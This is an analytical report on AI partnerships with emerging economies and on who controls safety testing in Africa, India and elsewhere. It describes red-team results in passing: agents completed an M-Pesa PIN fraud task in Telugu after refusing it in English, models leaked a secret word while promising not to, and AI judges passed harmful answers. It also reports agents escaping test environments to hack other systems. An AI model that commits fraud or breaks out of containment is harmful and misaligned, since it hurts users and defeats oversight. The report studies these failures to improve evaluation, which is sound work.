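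Suppose a project received $1 million in credits and $1 million in cash. If it spent all the cash on software and training, it would reach more patients sooner. If it instead set aside 5% of the cash for evaluation, the $50,000 would pay several local doctors to write and mark a few hundred test cases, giving the project a way to notice if the tool was dangerous. The published breakdown of the funding does not show whether any recipient has to make this choice, or who would own the test.

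The foundation is also better placed than a ministry to ask for such a test, because Anthropic wants the foundation's money and its contacts in the countries where the foundation works. But the foundation has put its name and funds into the project, so it would also prefer a good result. Its staff would be more independent judges than the supplier's, but less so than an agency that had no part in the programme.

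### IndQA and the ownership of local tests

Some companies do pay local people to write tests. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian life and culture, made with 261 experts from across India. The questions cover ten subjects, including food, history, religion, literature, and law and ethics, in 12 languages or varieties, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The experts wrote the questions in these languages instead of translating an American test, so they could ask things that an American author might not have thought of.

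Each question comes with an ideal answer and a list of items that a good answer should contain. The experts give each item a weight, and an AI model checks which items the answer covers. In an invented example about inheritance, an answer might earn eight points for naming the right law, six for explaining who inherits, four for an exception and two for clear wording. An answer that names the law and the exception but gets the heirs wrong and is badly written would score 12 out of 20, or 60%. A family that relied on it could still lose its house, so a safety test would have to fail any answer that gets the heirs wrong, whatever its total score.

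The way OpenAI selected questions also limits what an IndQA score means. It tested the experts' draft questions on several of its strongest models and kept those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. If a model answered 80% of 10,000 draft questions well, and OpenAI kept only the 2,000 it got wrong, the model would score close to zero on the final test. IndQA is therefore useful for measuring progress on hard questions, but not for estimating how often a chatbot will mislead people in Lucknow.

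GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored about 35% on IndQA. OpenAI warned against using the benchmark to rank languages, because each language has different questions, and said that its selection of questions could disadvantage its own models relative to competitors'. The scores are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

OpenAI effectively owns IndQA, because it chose the purpose, the format and the models used to filter the questions, and it ran the tests. The experts had a real share of design authority, since they decided what a good answer contains. In the terms of Adan and colleagues, IndQA probably still counts as extractive collaboration, because the company controlled the infrastructure and much of the design. That label seems harsher than the work deserves. Indian users benefit if developers start to compete on Odia and Kannada, and few Indian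 institutions could have persuaded OpenAI to take their questions as seriously as its own.

But IndQA is not safety capacity. Most of its subjects are cultural, and a poor answer about a film or a recipe does little harm. On the five levels, the experts contributed content to a test that someone else ran. The 261 experts may have learned to write precise scoring rules, and that skill could be valuable to an Indian regulator if it identified and hired some of them. To build a safety test with the same method, they would have to start from harms such as missed emergencies or false legal advice, keep the easy questions as well as the hard ones, and be able to run the test whenever a model changes.

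### The ten agreements compared

In the table, "yes" means the partners named a product, a group of people or a number. "General" means they named only a subject or an intention. "Unpublished" means the announcements and reports discussed above contain no such term.

| Partners | Model access or credits | Deployment | User training | Developer training | Local-language data or tests | Safety evaluation | Right to publish results | Regulator's role |
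|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic and Kenya | Unpublished | General | General | General | Unpublished | General | Unpublished | General |
| OpenAI and Chile | Unpublished | General | General | General | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Meta and Reliance | Yes | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
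| Google and Reliance | Yes | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI and Tata | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic and Infosys | Yes | Yes | Unpublished | General | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Humain and its US partners | Yes | Yes | General | General | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
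| Alibaba's Singapore centre | Yes | Yes | General | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | Yes | General | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Rwanda's entry for local languages is "general" because the education partners said they might develop African-language models later. Kenya's entry for regulators is based on the promise to follow Kenyan law, which gives the authorities powers over data but no stated role in testing.

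Eight of the ten agreements name some form of model access, but none has published terms that give the partner a right to report its own test results. Governments are the most likely to raise safety evaluation, which makes sense because they answer for public services, but their agreements are also the least specific about money and staff. The commercial deals are worth far more and involve much more engineering. Partners in these deals have the best chance of becoming good at testing, though they also have the least reason to share the results. Alibaba's centre looks much like the American offers, but one Chinese programme is not enough for a general comparison of the two countries' companies. The Gates partnership has cash that could pay for independent tests, but no published terms set any of it aside for them.

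The developers have money for evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, the company announced in September 2026 that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation of its most advanced models. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That evaluation concerns severe risks from new models, so it would not replace a test of medical advice in Kinyarwanda. But $100,000, or 0.01% of that sum, would pay for a useful first test in Rwanda.

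### What the published terms leave out

Commercial contracts probably require more testing than the announcements suggest. Software buyers often refuse to accept a system until it passes agreed checks, and neither side sees a reason to publicize this. A lawsuit can make such terms public. Harris describes one in which a British contractor, European Dynamics, accused Nigeria of delaying a digital infrastructure project. Nigeria successfully defended itself, arguing that the contract treated the system as delivered only after it had passed a test of its technical specifications and legal procedures. The case was not about AI, but a health ministry could use the same kind of clause for a chatbot and limit how many emergencies it may miss.

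The omission of safety evaluation from a partnership announcement is more informative when the partner is a government. Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and Rwanda's ministers spoke repeatedly of safe and responsible use. If they had agreed on joint safety tests, they would have had good reason to announce them, as Anthropic did with Australia. The omission is therefore moderate evidence that testing was not a large part of the memorandum. The same omission is much weaker evidence about the Infosys and Reliance partnerships, because their announcements are mainly meant to attract customers.

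A signed agreement also can't show what people do afterwards. Rwandan programmers may be writing careful tests of Claude unprompted. Kenya's promise of cooperation on evaluation may lead to only one workshop. Staff lists, budgets and published test results would be better evidence. Rwanda could make its case easier to judge by publishing the memorandum and the method behind the first-year results. The government pays nothing under the education agreement, so that agreement has no price to keep secret.

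## Who designs the tests and who runs them

None of the ten agreements has public terms on who would control a safety test, but past evaluations give some idea of how partners divide that work. African teams have designed several broad tests of how AI models handle African languages, usually relying on computers or models that a company could withdraw. In international safety tests, Kenya's government wrote some of the tasks and other governments ran the models.

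Much of the evidence comes from Adan and colleagues' 2026 study, which introduced the PAAI framework. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

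| Project | What it evaluated | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the multilingual joint test | Refusal of harmful requests | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya in the agent joint test | Fraud and data leaks | Partly Africans | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in 6 languages | Africans | Others | Partial |
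| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | Africans | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | 3 tasks in 17 languages | Africans | Others | Partial |
| InkubaLM | A small African language model | Africans | Partly Africans | Partial |
| Sunbird | Speech recognition in 2 languages | Africans | Africans | High |
| SAfriSenti | The sentiment of tweets in 5 languages | Africans | Africans | High |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Fetal scans from 5 African countries | Others | Others | Not assessed |
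| Georgia Tech study | Cultural bias in medical models | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Qhala critique | OpenAI's HealthBench, on paper only | Africans | None used | For the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in African universities | Africans | None used | For the analysis only |

African teams reached high independence only where they controlled both the design and the resources. The two teams that did so also had an easier subject, because they tested speech recognition and the mood of tweets with models they could train or adapt themselves. A team that wants to know whether ChatGPT gives safe advice in Kinyarwanda has to test someone else's model. Only three of the twelve projects count as safety testing in the study, so the results are better evidence of who can evaluate AI in general than of who can test it for danger.

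### Research on provider credits

Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed the Uhura benchmark by translating two English tests into six African languages. It then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their APIs. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of Uhura's co-authors. The team chose the design and published its results independently, but it could not have continued testing without the companies' consent.

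AfroBench combined 22 datasets and ran on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. Its designers made a smaller version that others could run more cheaply. IrokoBench needed five sources of support: computing credits from Oracle, research programmes at OpenAI and Google, a grant from Cohere's research arm and money from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets. The team had to apply for each separately, and each was short-term.

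These arrangements are enough for a single good study but poorly suited to monitoring. If the developer releases a new version after the credits run out, the team has to apply again, and the developer decides whether to support another test of its own product. According to Adan and colleagues, none of the programmes these projects used offers long-term access that renews automatically. The commercial programmes also don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish.

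The study reports no case of a company withdrawing credits after an unfavourable result. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers looked for projects with public documentation, and a team that lost its credits and gave up would probably not have been in the sample.

Lelapa AI, a South African company, also used credits but was in a stronger position. It trained and tested its own language model, InkubaLM, on eight high-end graphics processors that Microsoft provided free through Azure. Microsoft could end the credits, but Lelapa would keep the model and could move it to another company's computers. This may explain why only Lelapa was rated as having partial control of its resources, even though the study's rule counts any provider credits as partial control. The coders treated the resources behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as entirely external. The study still rated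 all four projects as partially independent.

### When hardware was not the obstacle

Some useful evaluations need very little computing. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The work took the equivalent of about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for it. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $60. The speech data were much harder to obtain, since the team selected its Kinyarwanda material from 1,400 hours of recordings.

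SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding at all. Researchers at two South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets and used their universities' computers, with some paid cloud services. Volunteers who spoke the languages helped to label the tweets, and the team's reliance on them limited the scale of the project. (Two of the seven authors of the PAAI study work at one of these universities, the University of the Witwatersrand.)

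The Barcelona study shows that cheap computing does not by itself give local researchers control. The team trained a model on Spanish fetal ultrasound scans and tested it on scans from 120 patients in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. The model was highly accurate on the African scans after the team adapted it with data from a few local patients. All of this ran on one consumer graphics card, but the design and analysis took place in Spain, and the paper credits its ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images.

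Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals lacked the necessary combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. The published record does not show whether any hospitals had asked for a larger role. A hospital that wanted to repeat the study would have needed someone with the skills and paid time to do the analysis, and another graphics card would not have helped much.

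This narrows the study's claim that independence follows control of infrastructure. Of the resources PAAI counts as infrastructure, computers look easiest to get in these cases, at least for small tests. Paid staff and lasting access to other people's models look harder to get.

### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Kenya was the only African country at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, in which the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The model did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in that analysis.

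*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise that followed in February 2025. The institutes wanted to know whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten, wrote the guide for human markers and led the analysis. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests.

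Kenya's staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the report. They noticed failures that a count of refusals could miss. Some answers included both a promise not to reveal a secret word and the word itself. Others gave some of the steps for an illegal act before explaining that the act was illegal.

Kenya did more in the July 2025 exercise, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The exercise tested agents, AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or payment services. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their simulated tools for a set of 156 tasks in each language. It also translated the full set into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

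One of Kenya's tasks required the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company. The agent had to persuade a customer to change the PIN for M-Pesa, a mobile-money service, through a fake website. Both agents tested refused when the instruction was in English but complied when it was in Telugu. Most of the other tasks came from public benchmarks, so the exercise might well have missed this kind of fraud without Kenya's contribution.

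Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the marking guides and led the analysis. Kenya gained a say in what the exercise tested, but neither report records Kenya running a model. On the five levels of capacity, Kenya's work counts as contributing substantial content to other people's tests.

### Why automated scoring was unreliable

Human marking is slow, so the institutes also tried using AI models as judges. In the agent exercise, their verdicts differed from those of human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories, and was about 40% for Kiswahili.

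The judges' weak language skills explain part of this. One of the two supports only English, according to its developer. In another of Kenya's fraud tasks, the agents posed as a sales representative and gave a customer payment instructions. Human markers found that both agents had fully carried out the fraud. The English-only judge reached the same verdict on the English version but passed the Telugu one.

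The agents also behaved more confusingly in some languages, which made them harder to judge. In the fraud tasks, one agent stopped partway through the fraud in 36% of Telugu cases, compared with 14% in English. Human markers counted a half-finished fraud as a failure, while the judges sometimes passed it. Some tasks broke down because a name in Telugu script no longer matched the same name in a simulated tool.

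The Kiswahili results help to separate these two causes. On fraud tasks, the English-only judge disagreed with the Kenyan markers about 22% of the time for one agent and 53% of the time for the other. The judge and the language were the same for both agents, so the difference between the two rates must come largely from the agents. The second agent often switched into English or asked for more information when it should have refused.

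Automated judges sometimes perform well in Kiswahili. In the earlier multilingual exercise, which used chat answers and a different judge, disagreement was 5% or less for Kiswahili, compared with 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a judge and a native Kiswahili speaker on the simpler task of deciding whether an English and a Kiswahili answer meant the same thing. But the judge treated "they're still learning" as equivalent to a Kiswahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness", which the human found much harsher.

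The problem extends beyond African languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which LLM judges agreed with humans significantly less in Bengali and Odia. In the agent exercise, Australia's section reports even higher disagreement rates for Mandarin than Kenya's does for Kiswahili, partly because the human markers could not assess some of the cases. The ranking of the three worst languages is therefore less certain than it looks. Humans also disagree with each other, so not every difference is the LLM judge's mistake.

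Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring tools worked worst for the languages of participants who had the least control over the tools, though they do not claim that the lack of control caused the poor results. The exercise reports fit that pattern poorly, and the technical explanations are more convincing. Singapore led the agent exercise and handled Hindi itself, while Canada wrote the section on Telugu. Japan helped lead the multilingual exercise, yet the judge did worst in Japanese.

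Control matters more once someone finds a fault. France thought the judge's instructions included an unnecessary question, so it rewrote them and reran the whole benchmark on a model it hosted itself. Kenya concluded that the judges needed calibrating for Swahili and recommended calibration to others, but it had no model to run, so it could not easily have tested the remedy.

A health ministry that uses an AI judge for its triage test should also look beyond the overall rate of disagreement. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, human markers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge accepted 40 of them. The judge and the markers disagreed in only 10% of cases, but the judge missed half of the bad answers. If the same happened with the triage chatbot, the ministry would badly undercount the emergencies the chatbot missed. To detect such errors, its doctors could mark a random sample of the answers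 the judge passed.

### Why Kenya may not have run the models

National income alone cannot explain how the institutes divided the work. Canada is rich, but it too has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Like Kenya, it translated, marked answers and wrote about particular languages. Japan ran its own tests in the multilingual exercise but has no recorded runs in the agent exercise, which suggests that an institute able to run models may still leave that work to others.

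The institutes may simply have agreed to specialise. Seah and colleagues write that the participants split the cybersecurity analysis "for efficient division of resources". They give this reason only for that analysis, but it makes sense for the rest of the exercise too. Running the same tasks on one platform keeps the results comparable, and Singapore could not easily replace Kenya's Kiswahili speakers.

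Other evidence suggests that Kenya had less choice about whether to run the tests. Its institute was one of four that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it. The other three, from Australia, France and South Korea, all ran models, but Kenya's did not. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya's institute as having a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing on the public record. Canada could presumably have found computers if it had wanted to run the tests, whereas Kenya might have had to ask a donor or a company for them.

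Permission was probably not the main obstacle to repeating the multilingual exercise, although Adan and colleagues stress that the records give Kenya no right to do so. Both models had open weights, and Singapore had published the test questions and its testing software, so Kenya could have repeated much of the exercise without asking anyone, given enough computers and staff time. The agent exercise would have been harder to repeat because one of its two agents was a closed model.

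These findings rest entirely on documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other participants. Kenyan staff, for example, may have run models that no report mentions. There are also only ten institutes and three exercises, the last in July 2025. Two of the exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the two halves of the study are not fully independent. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could show whether Kenya chose its role.

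In June 2026 Kenya's government set up a cabinet committee to steer AI strategy and put safeguards in place, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Capital FM Kenya reported in September that the country would lead an African AI safety initiative. Eswatini has opened a standards centre intended to reduce dependence on outside assessments, Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. If these bodies have computers and testers and publish results, that would show they can do more than coordinate.

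### How far the findings apply to company partnerships

The projects that ran on credits are the best guide to company partnerships, because companies offer ministries much the same thing. These projects suggest that local experts can design a serious test with a supplier's help and publish the results, but that the supplier will usually decide whether they can repeat the test. A ministry has more influence than a research group if its contract is worth a lot to the supplier, but Rwanda, for example, pays nothing under its education agreement.

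The joint exercises are a weaker guide to partnerships with developers, because Singapore's institute was not selling the models it tested and the participants mainly wanted to improve their methods. A developer that led a similar exercise with a ministry would be helping to evaluate its own product and would have a reason to prefer easy tasks or a lenient judge. Kenya's experience may therefore understate the problem.

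In another respect, a company partnership could give a country more than the joint exercises gave Kenya, because a government that already uses a model through an API can send it test questions directly. Rwanda's developers have access to Claude and could run a small test now if their terms of use allow it. But they may lack good questions, people to mark the answers and an instruction from their government to do the work.

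Kenya has test questions and people to grade the answers. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed the declaration days after Anthropic had named the country in a threat report. Developers base such reports on usage records that outsiders cannot normally see. With its own access to Claude, Kenya's institute could at least run a task it wrote in 2025, which tests whether a model would help someone steal an M-Pesa PIN, in English and in Kiswahili.

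## How reliance on foreign models limits domestic oversight

Kenya's institute can run its M-Pesa test on Claude only while Anthropic and the US government allow Kenyans to use the model. Every ministry that uses an American model through an API likewise depends on the model's developer and the US government for continued access.

### The argument from dependence

To oversee an AI system, a government must be able to examine it and make the developer act on the findings. A country that uses a foreign model through an API needs the developer's consent for both, and sometimes the consent of the developer's government. Deployment partnerships rarely change this, because they seldom give the partner deeper access to the model or any power to make the developer act.

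The argument is broadly sound, but the host country is less helpless than it implies. The health ministry can run its triage test through an ordinary account if the terms of service allow it, although it would need more than that to examine the next model before release. The ministry can also switch off the chatbot without the developer's help, but only the developer can repair the underlying model.

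The claim about partnerships describes the agreements companies and governments usually write, but they could write different ones. Australia's agreement with Anthropic includes joint safety evaluations, so a partnership can widen oversight if the host government asks for such evaluations and has the staff to do them.

Deployment can also weaken oversight by making a system harder to switch off, even if a ministry keeps all its legal powers. Switching off a chatbot in one pilot clinic inconveniences a few nurses. If 400 clinics depend on it, and the ministry has reassigned the staff who used to answer patients' messages, an official may keep a flawed service running because shutting it down looks worse.

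### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Since June 2026, foreign users of the most advanced American models have needed the US government's consent as well as the developer's. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system. It began with an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement.

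Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5 to the public and was offering Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

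US officials apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and wrote that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and foreign regulators could not check its account against a letter that did not explain the danger.

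The US government treated its allies no better than anyone else. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). EU and American officials also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Washington had not committed to it by 22 June (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*). On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, all of them American companies and agencies.

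The US Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The model was available worldwide again the next day.

The practical damage abroad seems to have been modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have built a service on it, and services built on Anthropic's older models could keep running. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported that Indian experts saw "no direct impact yet" on 13 June, although India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Some businesses say they were harmed. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government because its Canadian staff had lost access.

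During the loss of access, however, no evaluator outside Anthropic and the few organisations that had regained access could repeat a test on either model. This was when governments most needed to know whether the alleged weakness was real.

A second American supplier offers little protection against this kind of order. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Rwanda's health ministry deals with both companies, so it could use OpenAI's models if Anthropic's failed a test, but it could not count on that option if Washington restricted the newest models of both.

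### Whether the order was legal

US export law may not cover remote use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has held that potential access to a technology does not alone amount to receiving it. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on millions of its answers.

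The essay also found that the order did not match the rule it cited. The rule concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more inclined to believe that the government had the authority, but thought the facts were unclear.

A court ruling against the order would make another one less likely. But it would do little for a foreign ministry in the first days of a new dispute, because most companies with 90 minutes to decide would probably obey immediately and then negotiate instead of suing, as Anthropic did.

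Some governments and researchers drew broader lessons. India began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*), and participants in the debate there proposed a fund of ₹500 billion a year (Stan, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, 2026). A paper from the University of Surrey advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a commercial contract cannot bind the US government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" withdraw the best models undercut its own programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). That programme backs OpenAI's agreement with Chile.

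### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute is a hard test of the argument because it has expertise that most countries lack. It helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

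That goodwill proved unreliable in the autumn. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had never done this with an earlier model, and it did not tell ITPro why. OpenAI, by contrast, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

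Later that month, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute saw them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had reversed course by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Within about six weeks, a company and then a government had limited what Britain could test, and Britain had no legal means of stopping either.

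The rules for other countries are harder to know because Washington kept its framework for advanced models secret after completing it in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access, and in October Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. If Britain has to ask for early access, Kenya and Rwanda can hardly assume they will get it. But they don't need early access to test a chatbot that is already on the market, which is the more urgent job for a health ministry.

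### China's draft export controls and the location of computers

A country that relied on Chinese models would still face this problem, though the Chinese government proposes to control different things. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, as well as technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

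If a ministry wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted, unpublished model on the ministry's own servers, the company might need Beijing's permission under the draft list. Installing the model there could give the ministry's testers a copy that nobody changes without telling them. The draft would not prevent the ministry from sending its patients' questions to the company's servers in China instead. Compared with the American order, a rule of this kind restricts ordinary users less but restricts customers who want control more. The list was still a draft in October, so the final version may differ.

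The location of AI computing hardware also affects what a government can regulate. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where large cloud companies offer chips for AI. In its terms, the Compute North hosts chips suited to training advanced models, the Compute South hosts chips better suited to running finished ones, and most countries belong to a "Compute Desert" with neither. A government can set conditions for data centres on its own soil, such as forbidding operators to run any model that has not passed an audit. Countries in the Compute South could use this power when a company deploys a model, but countries in the desert have no such data centres to regulate.

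The study helps to explain why governments want local data centres, but these do not guarantee access to foreign models. The American order of June 2026 applied to a company and restricted its users by nationality, wherever the servers were, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Johannesburg would not have kept Fable 5 available to Emiratis or South Africans. The study's map covers public cloud services, so it may miss computers that governments and universities own.

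### Blocking Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Two emerging economies, Malaysia and Indonesia, showed in January 2026 that a government can sometimes make a foreign developer act. People on the social network X had been using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January. It judged their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on user reports and did not address the risks in the tool's design. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

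X restricted the tool within days, announcing that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after its regulator was satisfied that X had added safeguards, and said it would keep watching. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after accepting a letter in which X set out its measures. It made the return conditional and warned that it would block Grok again if it found new violations.

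The harm was visible in the pictures, so neither government needed X's permission to examine the system. Both could also set a condition for the model's return without knowing how it worked. This suggests that a country can take some action even without special access.

The blocks are weaker evidence that such countries can enforce a safety standard in general. Britain, the EU, India and California were also putting pressure on X, so it is hard to tell how much Indonesia and Malaysia achieved alone. People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Indonesia's public terms also relied heavily on the company's own description of its fixes. To check those fixes, officials would have to keep trying to produce the forbidden images, using different wordings and several languages.

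Grok was also easy to give up, because no hospital or tax office in Jakarta depended on it and few people would defend the images in public. If a government blocked the model behind its own triage service, patients would notice the same day. The government might also never learn that it had a reason to act, because a missed emergency is less visible than an indecent photograph.

### Brazil's orders and its AI bill

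In 2024, Brazil used a data protection law to make Meta change how it trained AI on Brazilians' data. In July, its data protection authority ordered the company to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. Meta suspended some of its AI features in Brazil. At the end of August, the authority let the training resume under a plan that required Meta to notify users, make it easier for them to object, and exclude the data of people under 18.

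The fine is unlikely to have worried Meta, since it would have come to only 18.25 million reais, or a little over $3 million, over a whole year. Meta had more to lose from a long dispute in a country with over 100 million Facebook users, where the authority could forbid it to use their data. The authority knew what Meta was doing because Meta had announced it in a new privacy policy, so it did not have to test a model. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether Brazil could detect a dangerous model.

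Brazil has found it harder to write rules for AI itself. The Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 after removing social media recommendation algorithms from the bill's list of high-risk systems. The Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment* attributes this change to lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google, though it dates the change to 2025. Companies did lobby on the bill, but opposition senators also wanted the change, so lobbying may not have been decisive.

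The same article raises a concern about African countries, where regulators have fewer staff, and reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy. Companies can offer useful technical advice on such a strategy, but they also have a reason to steer it towards training and adoption and away from tests that could delay their products. A government that depends on a company for credits or legal advice may hesitate to offend it, even if the company makes no threat.

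### How much market size explains

The EU has powers that most of these countries lack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. It is too early to know what the powers will achieve.

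A law requiring foreign developers to make safety changes is credible when the country has a large market. Suppose a change costs a developer $20 million a year. The developer would probably make it to keep a market that earns $2 billion a year, but might leave one that earns $5 million. A small country could have more success demanding what the EU already requires, because the developer would already have done most of the work. Countries can also act together, as Indonesia and Malaysia almost did, so that a developer would lose more revenue by ignoring them.

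But size is only part of the explanation. Malaysia has about 35 million people and still obtained a change to Grok, partly because the fix was easy and there was pressure from elsewhere. Brazil already had a law and an authority willing to enforce it. India is one of the world's largest AI markets but has mostly chosen to advise companies. In March 2024 its IT ministry told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indians. Startups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

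Market size also gives regulators leverage only over a company that wants to sell in their market. It did not help the EU or India in June 2026, when the US government forbade the sale. The Commission has little power over a model that never enters the European market, even if criminals elsewhere use it against European hospitals.

### What India's AI safety institute can test

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, planning it as a hub that works with universities, companies and other partners rather than as one central laboratory. Projects under the same government programme include tools for detecting deepfakes, a study of gender bias in language models for farming, and software that attacks language models to find their weaknesses. These projects suit a country where many people encounter AI through forged videos or advice in their own language.

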